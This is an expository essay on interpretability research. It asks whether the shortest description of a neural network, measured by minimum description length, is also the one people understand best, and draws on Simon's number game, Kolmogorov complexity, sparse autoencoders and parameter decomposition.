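# Description Length and Human Comprehension of Neural Networks

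## Two measures of a description: its length and whether a person can follow it

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. A network is a very large collection of numbers adjusted during training. Nobody wrote down what the numbers do, so researchers have to work out a description afterwards, and many of their methods search for the shortest accurate one. Information theory gives a way to measure that length in bits. Whether a person can follow the description is a separate question, which psychologists test by giving people problems to solve, and the two measures can give different results even for a children's game.

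### The number game

Herbert Simon, the economist and psychologist, described a game in which two players take turns picking numbers from 1 to 9, never the same number twice. The first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. The game is equivalent to noughts and crosses. When the numbers are arranged in a magic square, with 4, 9, 2 in the top row, 3, 5, 7 in the middle and 8, 1, 6 at the bottom, each of the eight rows, columns and diagonals adds up to 15. No other three of these numbers add up to 15, so the winning triples are exactly the lines on the board.

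The length of a description of the winning condition can be measured in bits, where one bit is a single yes-or-no choice. A choice among N options takes log2 N bits, a rule that comes from *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information* (Kolmogorov, 1968). Three different numbers from 1 to 9 can add up to any of the 19 sums from 6 to 24, so naming the winning sum takes about 4.2 bits. There are 84 possible triples, so naming one takes about 6.4 bits, and listing all eight winning triples takes about 51. The drawn board shows all eight at once.

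People nevertheless play better from the board. In *The Interaction between Perceptual and Cognitive Processes*, Zhang (1993) split 80 students evenly among four versions of the game. One version used numbers that had to add up to 15, and another used nine circles with the eight lines drawn between them. The computer moved first and could not lose, so the students had to discover how to force a draw and then draw ten games in a row within fifty games. Students with the line board succeeded more often than students with the numbers, and needed fewer games. In a second experiment, with 15 students per version and a different opening move by the computer, everybody succeeded, but students with the numbers again needed the most games.

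The other two versions marked each winning triple with a shared shape or a shared colour, so they also put all eight triples on the screen. Yet the shapes were as hard as the numbers in the first experiment, so displaying the triples is not enough to make the game easier. Zhang's explanation is that each display prompts a first guess. Students with the line board were drawn to the centre because it has the most lines running through it, and it was the correct reply. Students with the numbers picked large ones, which look like a quick way to 15 but were the wrong choice. Zhang also argues that familiarity with noughts and crosses cannot explain much, since students did as well with shapes and colours as with lines in the second experiment. That argument is less convincing for the first experiment, where students did better with the line board than with either. A follow-up, *Isomorphic Representations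 Lead to the Discovery of Different Forms*, found that people with a better representation also arrive at more general forms of the winning strategy.

The bit counts have a weakness of their own, which is that each leaves out the cost of its language.

| Description | Choice that it states | Bits | What the reader must already have |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sum | one of 19 sums | 4.2 | addition, and the fact that all winning triples share a sum |
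| The list | eight triples, each one of 84 | 51 | the idea of a triple |
| The magic square | one of 362,880 arrangements of nine numbers | 18.5 | the eight lines of a three-by-three grid |

The first code needs few bits because it can express only 19 games. If the winning triples had no common sum, it could not describe them at all. The 51 bits also depend on the choice of code. The order of the eight triples is irrelevant, and a code that ignored it would need only about 35 bits.

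### Description length and its reference language

The description length of a thing is the number of bits that it takes to state it in some fixed language. Statisticians use it to choose between explanations of data. Under the principle of minimum description length (MDL), the best hypothesis H for the data D is the one with the smallest total

L(H) + L(D|H).

L(H) is the length of the hypothesis. L(D|H) is the length of the data when described to a reader who already has the hypothesis. It is small if the hypothesis predicts the data well, because little is left to describe. A hypothesis that memorises everything has a small L(D|H) but a large L(H). The sum of the two terms is the length of a two-part code, and anyone who receives both parts can rebuild the data exactly.

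Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, compared two networks at predicting strings made of some a's followed by equally many b's. A small network that solves the task perfectly takes 139 bits to describe, and encoding the training strings with it takes another 1,532, for a total of 1,671. A rival network, found by a search with a standard penalty on large weights, encodes the strings in 1,515 bits but takes 600 to describe, for a total of 2,115. The first network has the lower total, so it is the MDL choice. It also did better on a test set of all strings up to a certain length, where it matched the best possible value and the rival scored 11.4% worse. Counting bits is different from counting parts, because a single weight could in principle encode an entire body of text in its digits, as Abudy and colleagues point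 out.

Their figures also depend on a code. They write weights as fractions, so 0.1 (1/10) has a shorter description than 0.02234 (1,117/50,000). In binary notation, 0.1 has no exact finite form, and the two numbers would rank differently under a code based on that notation.

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently found a way to remove most of this dependence by letting the language be any general-purpose programming language. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x and then stops. The language or machine used to measure this length is called the reference language. *Meaningful Information* explains that even this shortest program can be read as a two-part code, in which the first part is a machine and the second is the input from which that machine rebuilds x.

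The result that justifies the move is the invariance theorem, and the argument for it is short. Let p be the shortest Python program that prints x. Someone who works in LISP, another programming language, can write a Python interpreter in LISP once and for all and attach p to it. The combination is a LISP program for x, and it exceeds p by the length of the interpreter, whatever x may be. The same trick works in the other direction. Hence there is a constant c such that, for every x,

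|K_LISP(x) − K_Python(x)| ≤ c.

*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) uses this pair of languages and says that the constant may be large, but treats it as irrelevant for long enough strings. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) quotes Kolmogorov, who supposed that description lengths in reasonable languages would differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands.

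Hundreds of bits is a lot when ranking two short descriptions. Suppose x is shorter than y in one language. Changing the language can lengthen x by up to c and shorten y by up to c, so the order is safe only if the original gap exceeds 2c. If c is 300 bits, any gap below 600 bits can reverse. The two ways of stating the number game, by its sum and by its triples, differ by 47 bits, so a change of language could reverse their order. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* gives this as one reason the idealised theory is impractical, since people work with small samples. *LT^2C^2* (2013), a paper about the "language of thought" in which people might encode short sequences, describes a sharper form of the problem, which is that any given sequence has minimal complexity on some machine.

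So the theorem allows a person and a machine to rank the same descriptions differently, and there is evidence that people do measure length in their own units. *The Sciences of the Artificial* (Simon, 1996) describes experiments in which chess masters looked at a position from a real game for about five seconds and then rebuilt it almost without error, with 20 or more pieces on the board. Weak players could place hardly any of the pieces. When the pieces were arranged at random, the masters lost nearly all of their advantage. Simon interprets this to mean that a master stores each familiar relation among pieces as a single unit. If so, a master's description of a position from a real game is shorter than a beginner's.

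Kolmogorov complexity measures the length of a program but not the number of steps it takes to run, and no choice of constant would change that. A patient person with enough paper can in principle carry out any program by hand, but a program of a few hundred bits may take more steps than anyone could finish in a lifetime.

### Same information, different work

Simon (1978), in *On the Forms of Mental Representation*, calls two representations informationally equivalent if one can construct each from the other. They are computationally equivalent if one can also draw the same inferences from each with about the same amount of computation. *Informational equivalence but computational differences?* (Waszek, 2022) explains that Simon was trying to settle a dispute among psychologists over whether the mind contains pictures. His distinction also applies to anything a person reads.

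Simon gives the example of a rectangle twice as wide as it is high. One line divides it into two squares, another joins opposite corners, and the problem is to determine whether the lines cross inside the rectangle. A reader given the figure as propositions, along with the axioms of geometry, must prove a theorem. A reader given the coordinates of the corners can solve two equations, and one given a drawing can see the answer. All three representations contain the same information, but the propositions are generally the hardest for people to use and the drawing the easiest.

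Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, divide the work of using a description into three processes. A reader searches for the relevant items, recognises that they fit a known rule, and draws the inference. They roughly estimate the search needed for a geometry problem written in sentences and for the same problem drawn as a diagram. The formal version of the sentences has 48 elements in a list, so finding any one of them takes 24 checks on average. A typical rule needs about ten elements, or about 240 checks. In the diagram, the same ten sit together at one or two places, and the search falls to 24 or 48 checks. The inferences were the same in both versions. These figures come from a computer model of a problem solver, not from timing human readers, though Larkin and Simon consider the estimate conservative.

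The saving also depends on who is reading. Larkin and Simon give the example of Serbian and Croatian newspapers. They call the two languages essentially identical, but the Serbian papers use the Cyrillic alphabet and the Croatian papers use the Roman one, so readers of one struggle with the other. Changing the alphabet adds no information and hardly changes the length. Similarly, physics students who have never learned to reason from diagrams find them largely useless. Whether two descriptions are computationally equivalent therefore depends on the reader's skills.

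A good drawing does not make every question easy either. Simon imagined people answering questions about the magic square from memory. He expected them to name the number to the right of 3 quickly, the number below 5 more slowly, and the number diagonally above 3 more slowly still, as if they had stored the square as three rows and had to match one row against another. Two of the eight winning lines are diagonals, so a player who relies on memory may find those lines harder to check than a player who has the board on paper.

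### Testing comprehension

If a description suits only some readers and some questions, we have to test whether a person has understood it by giving them tasks. Simon proposed studying mental representations this way, by giving people information, asking them to do things with it, and seeing which tasks they find easy, hard or impossible. In one informal trial, he described the divided rectangle in words, added another diagonal, and asked people to compare two of that diagonal's segments. Most people could say which was shorter, but fewer than half could say by how much.

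Comprehension is a reader's ability, as measured by tests, to work out, predict and reason about what a mechanism does after studying a description of it. Four kinds of task test most of that ability, and the number game can illustrate them.

- *Working through a case.* A player has picked 2, 5 and 8. Has she won? (Yes.)
- *Predicting a new case.* A player holds 2 and 6. Which number would win? (7.)
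- *Predicting the effect of a change.* The winning sum becomes 16. Does a player with 4, 5 and 6 still win? (No.)
- *Finding an error.* Somebody's list of winning triples includes 3, 4 and 7. What is wrong with it? (They add up to 14.)

The best description depends on the task. The board is best for playing the game. If the required sum changes from 15 to 16, the board does not help, because its lines still add up to 15, but a reader who knows the sum rule only needs to add. A reader who has only the list of triples cannot tell if one entry is wrong. So a claim that one description is easier to understand than another is incomplete unless it specifies the task and the reader.

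Comprehension in this sense is separate from liking or believing an explanation. A reader may find an account satisfying and trust it completely but still fail all four tasks, or may dislike the sum rule and answer every question correctly. Ratings of clarity or trust measure something real, but they cannot replace the tests.

### Networks, features and faithfulness

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence in numerical form, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetical steps. Its weights, or parameters, are numbers that are set by training and stay the same from one input to the next. Its activations are the intermediate results, which change with every input. A neuron is a single unit that produces one activation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) reports that explaining a network neuron by neuron mostly fails, because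 single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or patterns in the activations that they can treat as one unit of meaning, and for circuits, which are sets of parts and connections that together carry out one task. They first break the network into parts, then describe what each part does, and finally check the descriptions.

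Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal, such as controlling or improving it. This definition fits the tests above.

A description must also be true of the network. Faithfulness is how closely a description matches what the network computes. In its weaker form, the description matches the network's outputs, and in its stronger form, it also matches the internal steps. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small network that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as hours do on a clock. A person might do such sums with simple carries, but the network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves. Researchers recognised the method only in retrospect. "It adds the two numbers and wraps round" is very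 short and faithful to the outputs, but it doesn't explain the internal steps, and an account of those steps in terms of carrying would be false.

The two-part code can take faithfulness into account. Let H be the description and D the network's behaviour. Each output that H gets wrong then requires a correction, which adds to L(D|H). But if D contains only outputs, a false account of the intermediate steps adds nothing to L(D|H). Measuring the stronger kind of faithfulness, which covers those steps, requires including the activations in D.

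No version of L(H) + L(D|H) includes a term for the reader's effort. Researchers may leave it out because they believe that understanding is compression, or because bits are easier to count than effort. Either way, the method assumes that a person who studies the shortest faithful description of a network will be able to work through its cases, predict new ones, foresee the effects of changes and spot mistakes. This assumption is testable, and the question is under what conditions it holds, for which readers and for which tasks.

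## The argument that understanding is compression

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin wrote that "comprehension is compression". Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, find the same idea across information theory and AI research. Zhang and Liu (2025), in *A Theory of Machine Understanding via the Minimum Description Length Principle*, write that "to understand is to compress". Their network, the Spectrum VAE, rewrites each input as a list of numbers that are either zero or positive. The combination of positive entries is called a spiking pattern. Zhang and Liu argue that the network reaches its minimum description length only if it uses as few spiking patterns as possible, and that each pattern must then represent one class of data. They conclude that a network trained to minimise description length will understand its data. The paper is entirely theoretical, assumes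 that the network generalises, and does not test whether people would recognise the classes.

Their slogan is about a network that compresses data. Interpretability researchers want a person to understand the network, which takes a longer argument:

1. A mechanism has structure to the extent that someone can describe it in fewer bits than a full record of what it does.
2. The structure that a capable network exploits tends to match concepts that people use.
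3. Human memory is small, so people can hold and use a shorter description more easily.
4. Therefore, the shortest faithful description of a network is the one that people will understand best.

### Structure as compressibility

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines structure as compressibility. In its example, an equation and the starting conditions are enough to reproduce an idealised pendulum's position at every moment, so nobody needs to store the positions. Ayonrinde and two different co-authors had earlier applied similar thinking to sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite another network's activity as a few active features.

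Structure shortens a description by making events easier to predict. An event to which a model assigns probability P takes −log2 P bits to report, so a fair coin toss takes one bit and an event with a 99% probability takes about 0.014. Queloz and Beckmann give the example of someone who reports every hour whether it is raining. Without a pattern, this takes 24 bits a day. If a cold front always brings six hours of rain, the reporter only has to give the hour at which the rain starts. A six-hour band that fits within one day can start at 19 different hours, so the report takes about 4.2 bits. Stating the rule also takes bits. If it takes 200 and there is one front a day, the total saving exceeds the length of the rule by the eleventh day.

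The usual objection is that a program can compress a text into a zip file without understanding it. Queloz and Beckmann add a human example. The astronomer Tycho Brahe spent two decades recording the positions of the planets, and Johannes Kepler reduced the records to three laws. A stenographer could also have made Brahe's catalogue much shorter by rewriting it in shorthand, but would have learned nothing about the planets. They reply that both men found structure, but the stenographer found it in the notation and Kepler found it in the motion of the planets, so only Kepler could predict where Venus would be next.

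This reply keeps the premise but weakens it. Somebody could shorten the file that stores a network's weights by noticing that certain strings of digits recur. The shorter file would be faithful, since it would reproduce every weight, but it would describe how a computer stores numbers. A short description shows that its author has found a regularity. To find out whether that regularity is in the network's mechanism, we have to see what the description predicts.

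### A representation and a process

*Understanding as Compression* (Wilkenfeld, 2019), the most developed philosophical account of this view, requires that a person be able to reconstruct the details from a brief representation. Wilkenfeld describes a fellow graduate student who memorised an entire proof about a system of logic for an exam and would have been lost if he had forgotten one step in the middle. A logician remembers the main points of such a proof, along with general methods, and can rebuild the rest.

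Wilkenfeld's definition compares two people. In a context C, person p1 understands an object o more than person p2 to the extent that p1 has a "representation/process pair" that meets these conditions:

- It can generate more information about o, of a kind that is useful in C.
- This information includes at least some higher-order information about what is relevant in C.
- It generates the information from an accurate representation with a "more minimal description length".

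The representation is what a person stores, and the process is what they do to unpack it. A short representation doesn't count as understanding if the person can't unpack it, because they can't generate anything from it. A computer can't do the unpacking for them. Wilkenfeld says that scientists who merely know which button launches a program that makes predictions would not understand much. By the same standard, a person could run a very short program that reproduces a network's behaviour and still understand very little about the network.

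Wilkenfeld says that, technically, not every compression is enough for understanding. If a proof contains a run of similar symbols, a quick rule for that run would save some memorising but would not help anyone understand the proof. He replies that his account concerns what would enable a person to reconstruct the information, and that people could hardly ever store a proof as a pattern of symbols. The reader is therefore already part of his definition, whereas the four-step argument measures length in a fixed reference language, whoever is reading. Wilkenfeld thinks the choice of language matters little if the language is expressive and the data rich enough, but this does not help with short descriptions of similar length.

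A commentator suggested to Wilkenfeld that his account relied entirely on usefulness, and that he could define understanding as useful knowledge. He answers that understanding has to generate answers to new cases, so the ratio of what a person stores to what the person can produce must matter. This is convincing when two people store the same amount or produce the same amount, but it is less clear how to compare them when one both stores and produces more. Suppose one reader can answer 100 questions about a network from a 1,000-bit description, and another can answer 500 from a 10,000-bit description. The first has the better ratio, but the second would do better on a test.

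Queloz and Beckmann reject the claim that understanding is compression and call compression the "representational shadow" of understanding. They define understanding a domain as having a mental model that is sensitive to the domain's structure and helps the system predict and compress the data. Compression follows from having such a model because the system doesn't need to store what it can predict.

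They also consider people who understand something they cannot put into principles, such as a chess grandmaster with a sense of position. They reply that the grandmaster has a compressed model too, although an unspoken one. In a similar case, the person of practical wisdom, they treat success in new situations as evidence of compression. The reply is plausible, but it makes the claim that understanding is compression hard to test. If success in new situations is the evidence of compression, nobody has measured a length, and no expert could be a counterexample.

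In *Compressing Graphs*, Morales Carbonell proposes that what a person understands has the form of a graph, a set of points joined by lines, and that people can compress it. This format suits neural networks, whose circuits researchers often draw as graphs. But Morales Carbonell notes that adding a falsehood can make a graph more compressible. Suppose four parts of a network each connect to the same four others, except that one of the 16 connections is missing. The false description "they are all connected" is four bits shorter than the true one, which also has to specify the missing connection. So the argument has to be about the shortest *faithful* description, and its conclusion depends on how strictly we measure faithfulness.

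### Whether people can learn a network's concepts

Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a reason to expect networks and people to have something in common, which is that the world contains regular patterns and training data are samples from the world. A network that does well on new data must have learned or approximated some of these patterns. However, two systems can track the same pattern with different concepts, so this reason doesn't establish the premise that networks' concepts match people's.

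They set out the possibilities with two collections of concepts, those that the machine can use and those that people can. People may be able to learn some of the machine's other concepts, given a good explanation. Alien concepts are the ones that affect the network's behaviour but that nobody could ever translate into human terms. Their *principle of explanatory optimism* limits how much such concepts matter, and has two forms:

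- **Strong:** people can understand everything that is important for the behaviour of the intelligence in question.
- **Weak:** people can understand most of its important behaviour.

Both forms apply to an intelligence that has "implicit explanatory knowledge" and falls within some "explanatory complexity class". Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave the definition of these classes to future work. The strong form also allows people enough time, concise explanations, memory devices and other tools. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument for either form, but they say that interpretability depends on the weak form and that a convincing case against it should make researchers consider changing direction.

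One important alien concept would refute the strong form. Refuting the weak form would take alien concepts that account for most of a network's behaviour, which researchers could measure by their share of the variation in its outputs. Either refutation would be hard to establish, because people may later explain what they can't explain now. The best evidence would probably be a feature whose removal changes the outputs a lot, but whose effects people still can't predict after years of trying with good tools. A mathematical proof about explanatory classes could also settle the matter, but only once somebody has defined those classes.

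The network that learned modular addition used Fourier transforms, which counts against the second premise because people do not add that way. But researchers already knew about Fourier transforms and could recognise them, as explanatory optimism predicts. This is one small network with a simple task, so we can learn little from it about large ones.

Queloz and Beckmann are less hopeful. They argue that people have to demonstrate their understanding to earn trust and have to teach it to others, and that these two needs push human understanding towards a few simple principles. A network trained only for accurate prediction has neither need. They expect it to reach what they call opaque understanding, which has high predictive power but is too complex for anyone to communicate, and they think many current networks already have it. Their expectation is theoretical, and they do not measure how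 much of any network is opaque.

Even the strong form of explanatory optimism does not imply that the shortest explanation is one people can understand. It implies only that some explanation exists that people can understand, perhaps after long study. That explanation may be much longer than the shortest one, which could use concepts that take a year to learn. A code could favor understandable explanations by giving short codewords to human concepts, but then the result would depend on whoever designed the code.

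### A proof too long to write down

The third premise has good support in extreme cases. Wilkenfeld points out that almost nobody remembers the first 50 Fibonacci numbers, but anyone who knows that each is the sum of the previous two can recreate them. Nagy, Orban and Wu also report in *Interplay of episodic and semantic memory arises from adaptive compression* that many experiments are consistent with treating memory as lossy compression, which discards some detail. A reader may therefore remember the gist of a description and forget its exceptions.

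Boolos (1987), in *A curious inference*, found a case where people can follow an argument only because somebody found a short version of it. The inference has five premises. If we read its symbols as being about whole numbers, as Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022), in *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, suggest, they are:

- f(x, 1) = 2
- f(1, y + 1) = f(1, y) + 2
- f(x + 1, y + 1) = f(x, f(x + 1, y))
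- 1 has the property D.
- If x has the property D, so does x + 1.

The conclusion is that f(5, 5) has the property D. The difficulty is that f(5, 5) is enormous. Under the premises, f(1, y) is 2y, f(2, y) is 2^y, and f(3, y) is a tower of y twos, each the exponent of the one below. So f(3, 4) is 65,536, and f(5, 3) is already a tower of 65,536 twos.

First-order logic can make statements about all numbers but not about all properties of numbers. The obvious first-order proof starts from 1 and applies the last premise repeatedly until it reaches f(5, 5). Boolos showed that without lemmas the number of steps is comparable to f(5, 5). Jeffrey Ketland, who had a computer check the inference, gives a lower bound, involving 65,536 repeated exponentiations, on the number of symbols. According to *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026), lemmas would not help because the lemma the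 proof needs is about properties, so first-order logic cannot express it.

The proof takes a page or two in second-order logic, which allows general statements about properties, or equivalently about sets. A set is *inductive* if it contains 1 and, for every number in it, the next number. A number is *reachable* if every inductive set contains it. The proof then goes as follows.

1. The values of y for which f(1, y) is reachable form an inductive set. This is because f(1, 1) is 2, which is reachable, and each later value adds 2 to the one before.
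2. If the values of y for which f(x, y) is reachable form an inductive set, the same holds for x + 1. Again f(x + 1, 1) is 2. Now suppose that f(x + 1, y) is reachable. Then it belongs to every inductive set, including the set for x, so f(x, f(x + 1, y)) is reachable too. By the third premise, that number is f(x + 1, y + 1).
3. Applying step 2 four times takes us from x = 1 to x = 5. Since 5 is reachable, it belongs to the set for x = 5, so f(5, 5) is reachable.
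4. By the last two premises, the numbers with property D form an inductive set. Every inductive set contains f(5, 5), so f(5, 5) has property D.

A reader who has followed this can also handle new cases. For example, f(6, 6) must have the property too, because step 2 works a fifth time. Nobody could learn that from the first-order proof, because it can't be written down.

The proof is shorter because of the two definitions. Benzmüller and colleagues gave the problem to automated theorem provers, which could not solve it unaided. When given definitions equivalent to "inductive" and "reachable", several found short proofs and discovered the necessary lemmas themselves. Kurt Gödel noticed the general effect in 1936. Ketland explains that for any computable function, however fast it grows, infinitely many theorems have proofs that shrink by more than that function when we move up one level of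 logic.

Boolos's example supports the argument less than it may seem to. The long first-order proof has many symbols but a small Kolmogorov complexity, because it repeats one step and a short program could print it. That program would not help a reader who doubted that the repetition would ever reach f(5, 5), whereas the short proof settles that doubt. The first-order proof is unreadable because it has so many symbols, and its Kolmogorov complexity does not reflect that number.

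The example also compares a page or two with something that would not fit in the universe, so it does not show whether a one-page proof is easier than a three-page one. Queloz and Beckmann similarly say that limited memory rules out overwhelmingly complex models but does not require especially concise ones.

Logicians can define "and", "or", "not" and the other connectives from just one, the Sheffer stroke, where A ↑ B means "not both A and B". A language with one connective is shorter to specify, but "A or B" becomes (A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B), and "A if and only if B", written as two conditionals joined by "and", takes eleven strokes. The philosopher Paul Humphreys used this as an objection to the idea that more unified systems are easier to understand. Wilkenfeld replies that most people can only memorise the Sheffer-stroke system by brute force, so it is not compression for them. Queloz and Beckmann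 reply that using one connective shortens L(M), the length of the model, by less than it lengthens L(D|M), the length of what people express with it. Their reply is better because anyone can check it by counting, but whether it holds depends on what the reader wants to do. They acknowledge that reducing the connectives to one is an insight for somebody who studies logic itself.

### If a premise holds only sometimes

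If people can learn the concepts behind most of a network's behaviour but not all of it, the shortest description may contain parts that no reader can use, and its length does not show which parts those are. Searching for the shortest description could make this worse, because the search favours an alien concept over a familiar one whenever the alien concept saves bits. Even if a network's concepts match human ones on average, those in the selected description may not.

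If people's limited memory instead only sets a maximum length for descriptions, researchers can reject any description that is far too long to read, but they cannot rank the rest by counting bits. In the number game, for example, the sum rule was shorter than the magic square but harder to use while playing.

Even if both premises hold only sometimes, the argument gives researchers a reason to look for short descriptions, because a description that is too long to read cannot help anyone and a shorter one may capture real structure. But researchers still need to give people the description and test what they can do with it.

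## What interpretability methods shorten, and whether the result is readable

Researchers who look for the shortest description of a network differ in what they describe. Some have shortened the record of a network's activations, others the list of weights it uses on each input, and others a proof that it performs its task accurately. They all report some link between short descriptions and meaningful ones, but they judged what was meaningful themselves or relied on a language model or a formula. None of these studies tested what independent readers could do with the descriptions.

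### Activations

Researchers usually train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to reconstruct a network's activations accurately from a large dictionary of features while keeping the number of active features low, because they expect people to find a short list of features easier to interpret. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose minimising the number of bits instead. They imagine using the SAE to send activations to a friend. The sender transmits z, the list of active features and their strengths, along with a decoder that turns such lists back into approximate activations. The description length is the total for both:

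DL(SAE) = |z| + |decoder|.

The friend accepts any reconstruction with an error below a tolerance ε. For activations x and their reconstruction x̂, the minimum description length at error ε is

MDL_ε(x) = min DL(SAE), subject to Loss(x, x̂) < ε.

This is a two-part code in which errors cost nothing up to ε and are unacceptable beyond it.

If L0 of the D features in the dictionary are active, and each strength takes B bits, z takes about L0 × (B + log2 D) bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues apply this to an SAE for GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. For each token (a word or part of a word), the SAE has about 65 active features out of 25,000. With 7 bits per strength, that comes to 1,405 bits. Sending GPT-2's 768 activations directly at the same precision takes 5,376 bits.

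At the other extreme, a dictionary could contain a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, so that only one feature was ever active. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for this option, but they seem to have multiplied the two terms in the brackets instead of adding them. Their formula gives about 2,006 bits. The SAE still has the shortest code, but by a much smaller margin. It also captures only 93% of the variation in the activations, while the alternatives capture all of it.

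These figures leave out the decoder. With 25,000 features of 768 numbers each, it contains 19.2 million numbers, or about 154 million bits at 8 bits per number. The SAE saves almost 4,000 bits per token compared with the raw activations, so the total savings exceed the decoder's size after about 39,000 tokens, and on a large dataset the decoder hardly affects the total length. The decoder matters more to a person, because someone who reads a list of 65 active features has to know what they mean, and the next token may have a different 65.

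Ayonrinde and colleagues tested their approach on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. They trained SAEs of various sizes to the same reconstruction error and compared their description lengths.

- SAEs with small dictionaries had many active features, which looked like tiny fragments of digits or diffuse patterns. Their descriptions were long because there were so many strengths to send.
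- SAEs with very large dictionaries had few active features, which looked like whole digits memorised from the data. Their descriptions were long because naming one entry in a large dictionary takes more bits.
- The SAE with the shortest description had features that looked like line segments or pen strokes, which could appear in several different digits.

Ayonrinde and colleagues judged these features by looking at a sample of them. Strokes seem more meaningful than scattered fragments, but they may not be easier to use than whole digits. Someone identifying the digit in an image would probably prefer a feature that looks like a 7. Strokes would be more useful for describing an unusual 7 or explaining how it differs from a 1. They also suggest that description length could reduce the need for human ratings, which are slow and expensive to collect. But we would first need human data to find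 out whether people best understand the SAEs with the shortest descriptions.

Counting bits also affects how finely an SAE divides its features. Larger SAEs tend to split one feature into several narrower ones, such as dozens of features for the letter P in different contexts. Ayonrinde and colleagues analyse a simple case with two features, A and B. An SAE can store those two, or store three that never occur together: A without B, B without A, and both at once. The second option always has fewer active features on average, so a penalty on active features favours it.

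Description length favours adding a third feature for the combination of A and B only when the two occur together often enough. Suppose that each occurs in 10% of inputs. If they are independent, they coincide in 1% of inputs, and reporting which features are present takes 0.94 bits per input with two features and 0.95 with three. If they coincide in 9% of inputs, the two features still take 0.94 bits, but the three take only 0.60. A reader who already has the concepts A and B may gain nothing from the third feature, however common the combination is.

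The choice of ε matters a lot for language models. In a LessWrong post (*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*), Bushnaq estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs then available at a single layer typically makes a model predict text as badly as one trained with less than a tenth of the computing power. Published scores can obscure this damage. In an example from the replies, a model has a prediction loss of 2, which rises to 3 with the SAE and to 13 when the activations are erased. Researchers could then report that the SAE recovers about 90% of the loss. A person who understands every feature of such an SAE might still have learned about a much weaker model.

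### Features that make sense separately

A short code can be impossible to read in pieces. Much of a zip file, for example, consists of instructions to copy earlier passages, so a section from the middle means little without what came before. A description of a network could be compact in the same way, with the meaning of each feature depending on which others are active. 25,000 features form about 312 million pairs, and many more larger groups.

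Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a second requirement, which they call independent additivity. If z_i is the activity of feature i and e is the explanation of some activity, then

e(Σ z_i) ≈ Σ e(z_i).

In other words, explaining several features together should amount to explaining each one and putting the explanations side by side. Their example is "big", "blue", "bouncy" and "ball", which together describe a big blue bouncy ball. The requirement rules out decoders that combine features in complicated ways, even if they would save bits, but it allows features to form trees. An SAE might have a feature for "animal" and report "bird" only when "animal" is active, which takes fewer bits than separate features for birds and all other animals. A reader can then study each tree by itself.

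An ordinary SAE meets the requirement in one sense, because its decoder gives each feature a fixed direction and adds the active ones together. But this doesn't guarantee that the features' meanings combine by addition. A "former president," for example, is not a president who is also former. The network's later layers also do more than add their inputs, so two features may together have an effect that neither has alone. Ayonrinde and colleagues say that independent additivity lets people predict the effect of changing one feature without knowing about the rest. This is the right kind of claim about comprehension, but they do not test it.

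### Weights

SAE features describe a network's intermediate results but not the weights that compute them. Parameter decomposition splits the weights themselves into simple parts, aiming for only a few to be needed on any one input. An early paper on the method, discussed in AXRP's *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (2025), linked it to compression in its title with the phrase "Minimizing Mechanistic Description Length". *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied a newer version, adversarial parameter decomposition, to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

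The weights that connect one stage of a network to the next form a matrix, W. The method writes it as a sum of subcomponents:

W ≈ Σ U_c V_cᵀ.

Each subcomponent measures how far the incoming activations point in the direction V_c and adds a proportional amount of the direction U_c to the output. Countless sets of subcomponents sum to the same matrix, so training has to select a useful set.

The *minimality* term limits the number of subcomponents each input needs. For every subcomponent and every token, a second network estimates a causal importance g between 0 and 1. If g is 0, removing some or all of the subcomponent at that token should not change the model's output, and if g is 1, the subcomponent has to stay. Training penalises the sum of |g|^p over all subcomponents, averaged over tokens, where p > 0.

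By itself, this penalty would permit a useless solution, in which each training example gets its own made-up component that produces the right output and all the others are declared unnecessary. The description of each example would then have a single item, but the components together would form a lookup table from which we would learn nothing about how the model works. Bushnaq and colleagues prevent this by requiring the output to stay the same whichever combination of unnecessary subcomponents is removed. During training, they test random combinations as well as combinations chosen by a search to disrupt the output as much as possible. The lookup table fails because its many made-up components interfere with each other when several are present at once.

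The *simplicity* term penalizes subcomponents that do several jobs. The form U_c V_cᵀ limits what each subcomponent can do, but one can still carry out two unrelated computations on different inputs, and Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some of their decompositions. They therefore add a penalty that rises slightly faster than the number of tokens on which a subcomponent is needed. Apart from a constant factor, a subcomponent that is fully necessary on n tokens adds n × log2(1 + n). One subcomponent needed on 200 tokens adds about 1,530, while two subcomponents, each needed on a different 100 of those tokens, add about 1,332 in total. The minimality term would be the same in both cases, since each token needs one subcomponent.

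The final decomposition used about 10,000 subcomponents, with an average of 205 needed per token. When the researchers kept only the subcomponents with an importance above zero, the model's prediction loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. As with the SAEs, the short description covers only part of what the model learned. A longer search for damaging combinations also broke the decomposition badly. Bushnaq and colleagues want it to be more robust, but they do not think it should withstand every attack, because a search can exploit random noise in parts of the network that hardly matter.

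### How the researchers scored the weights

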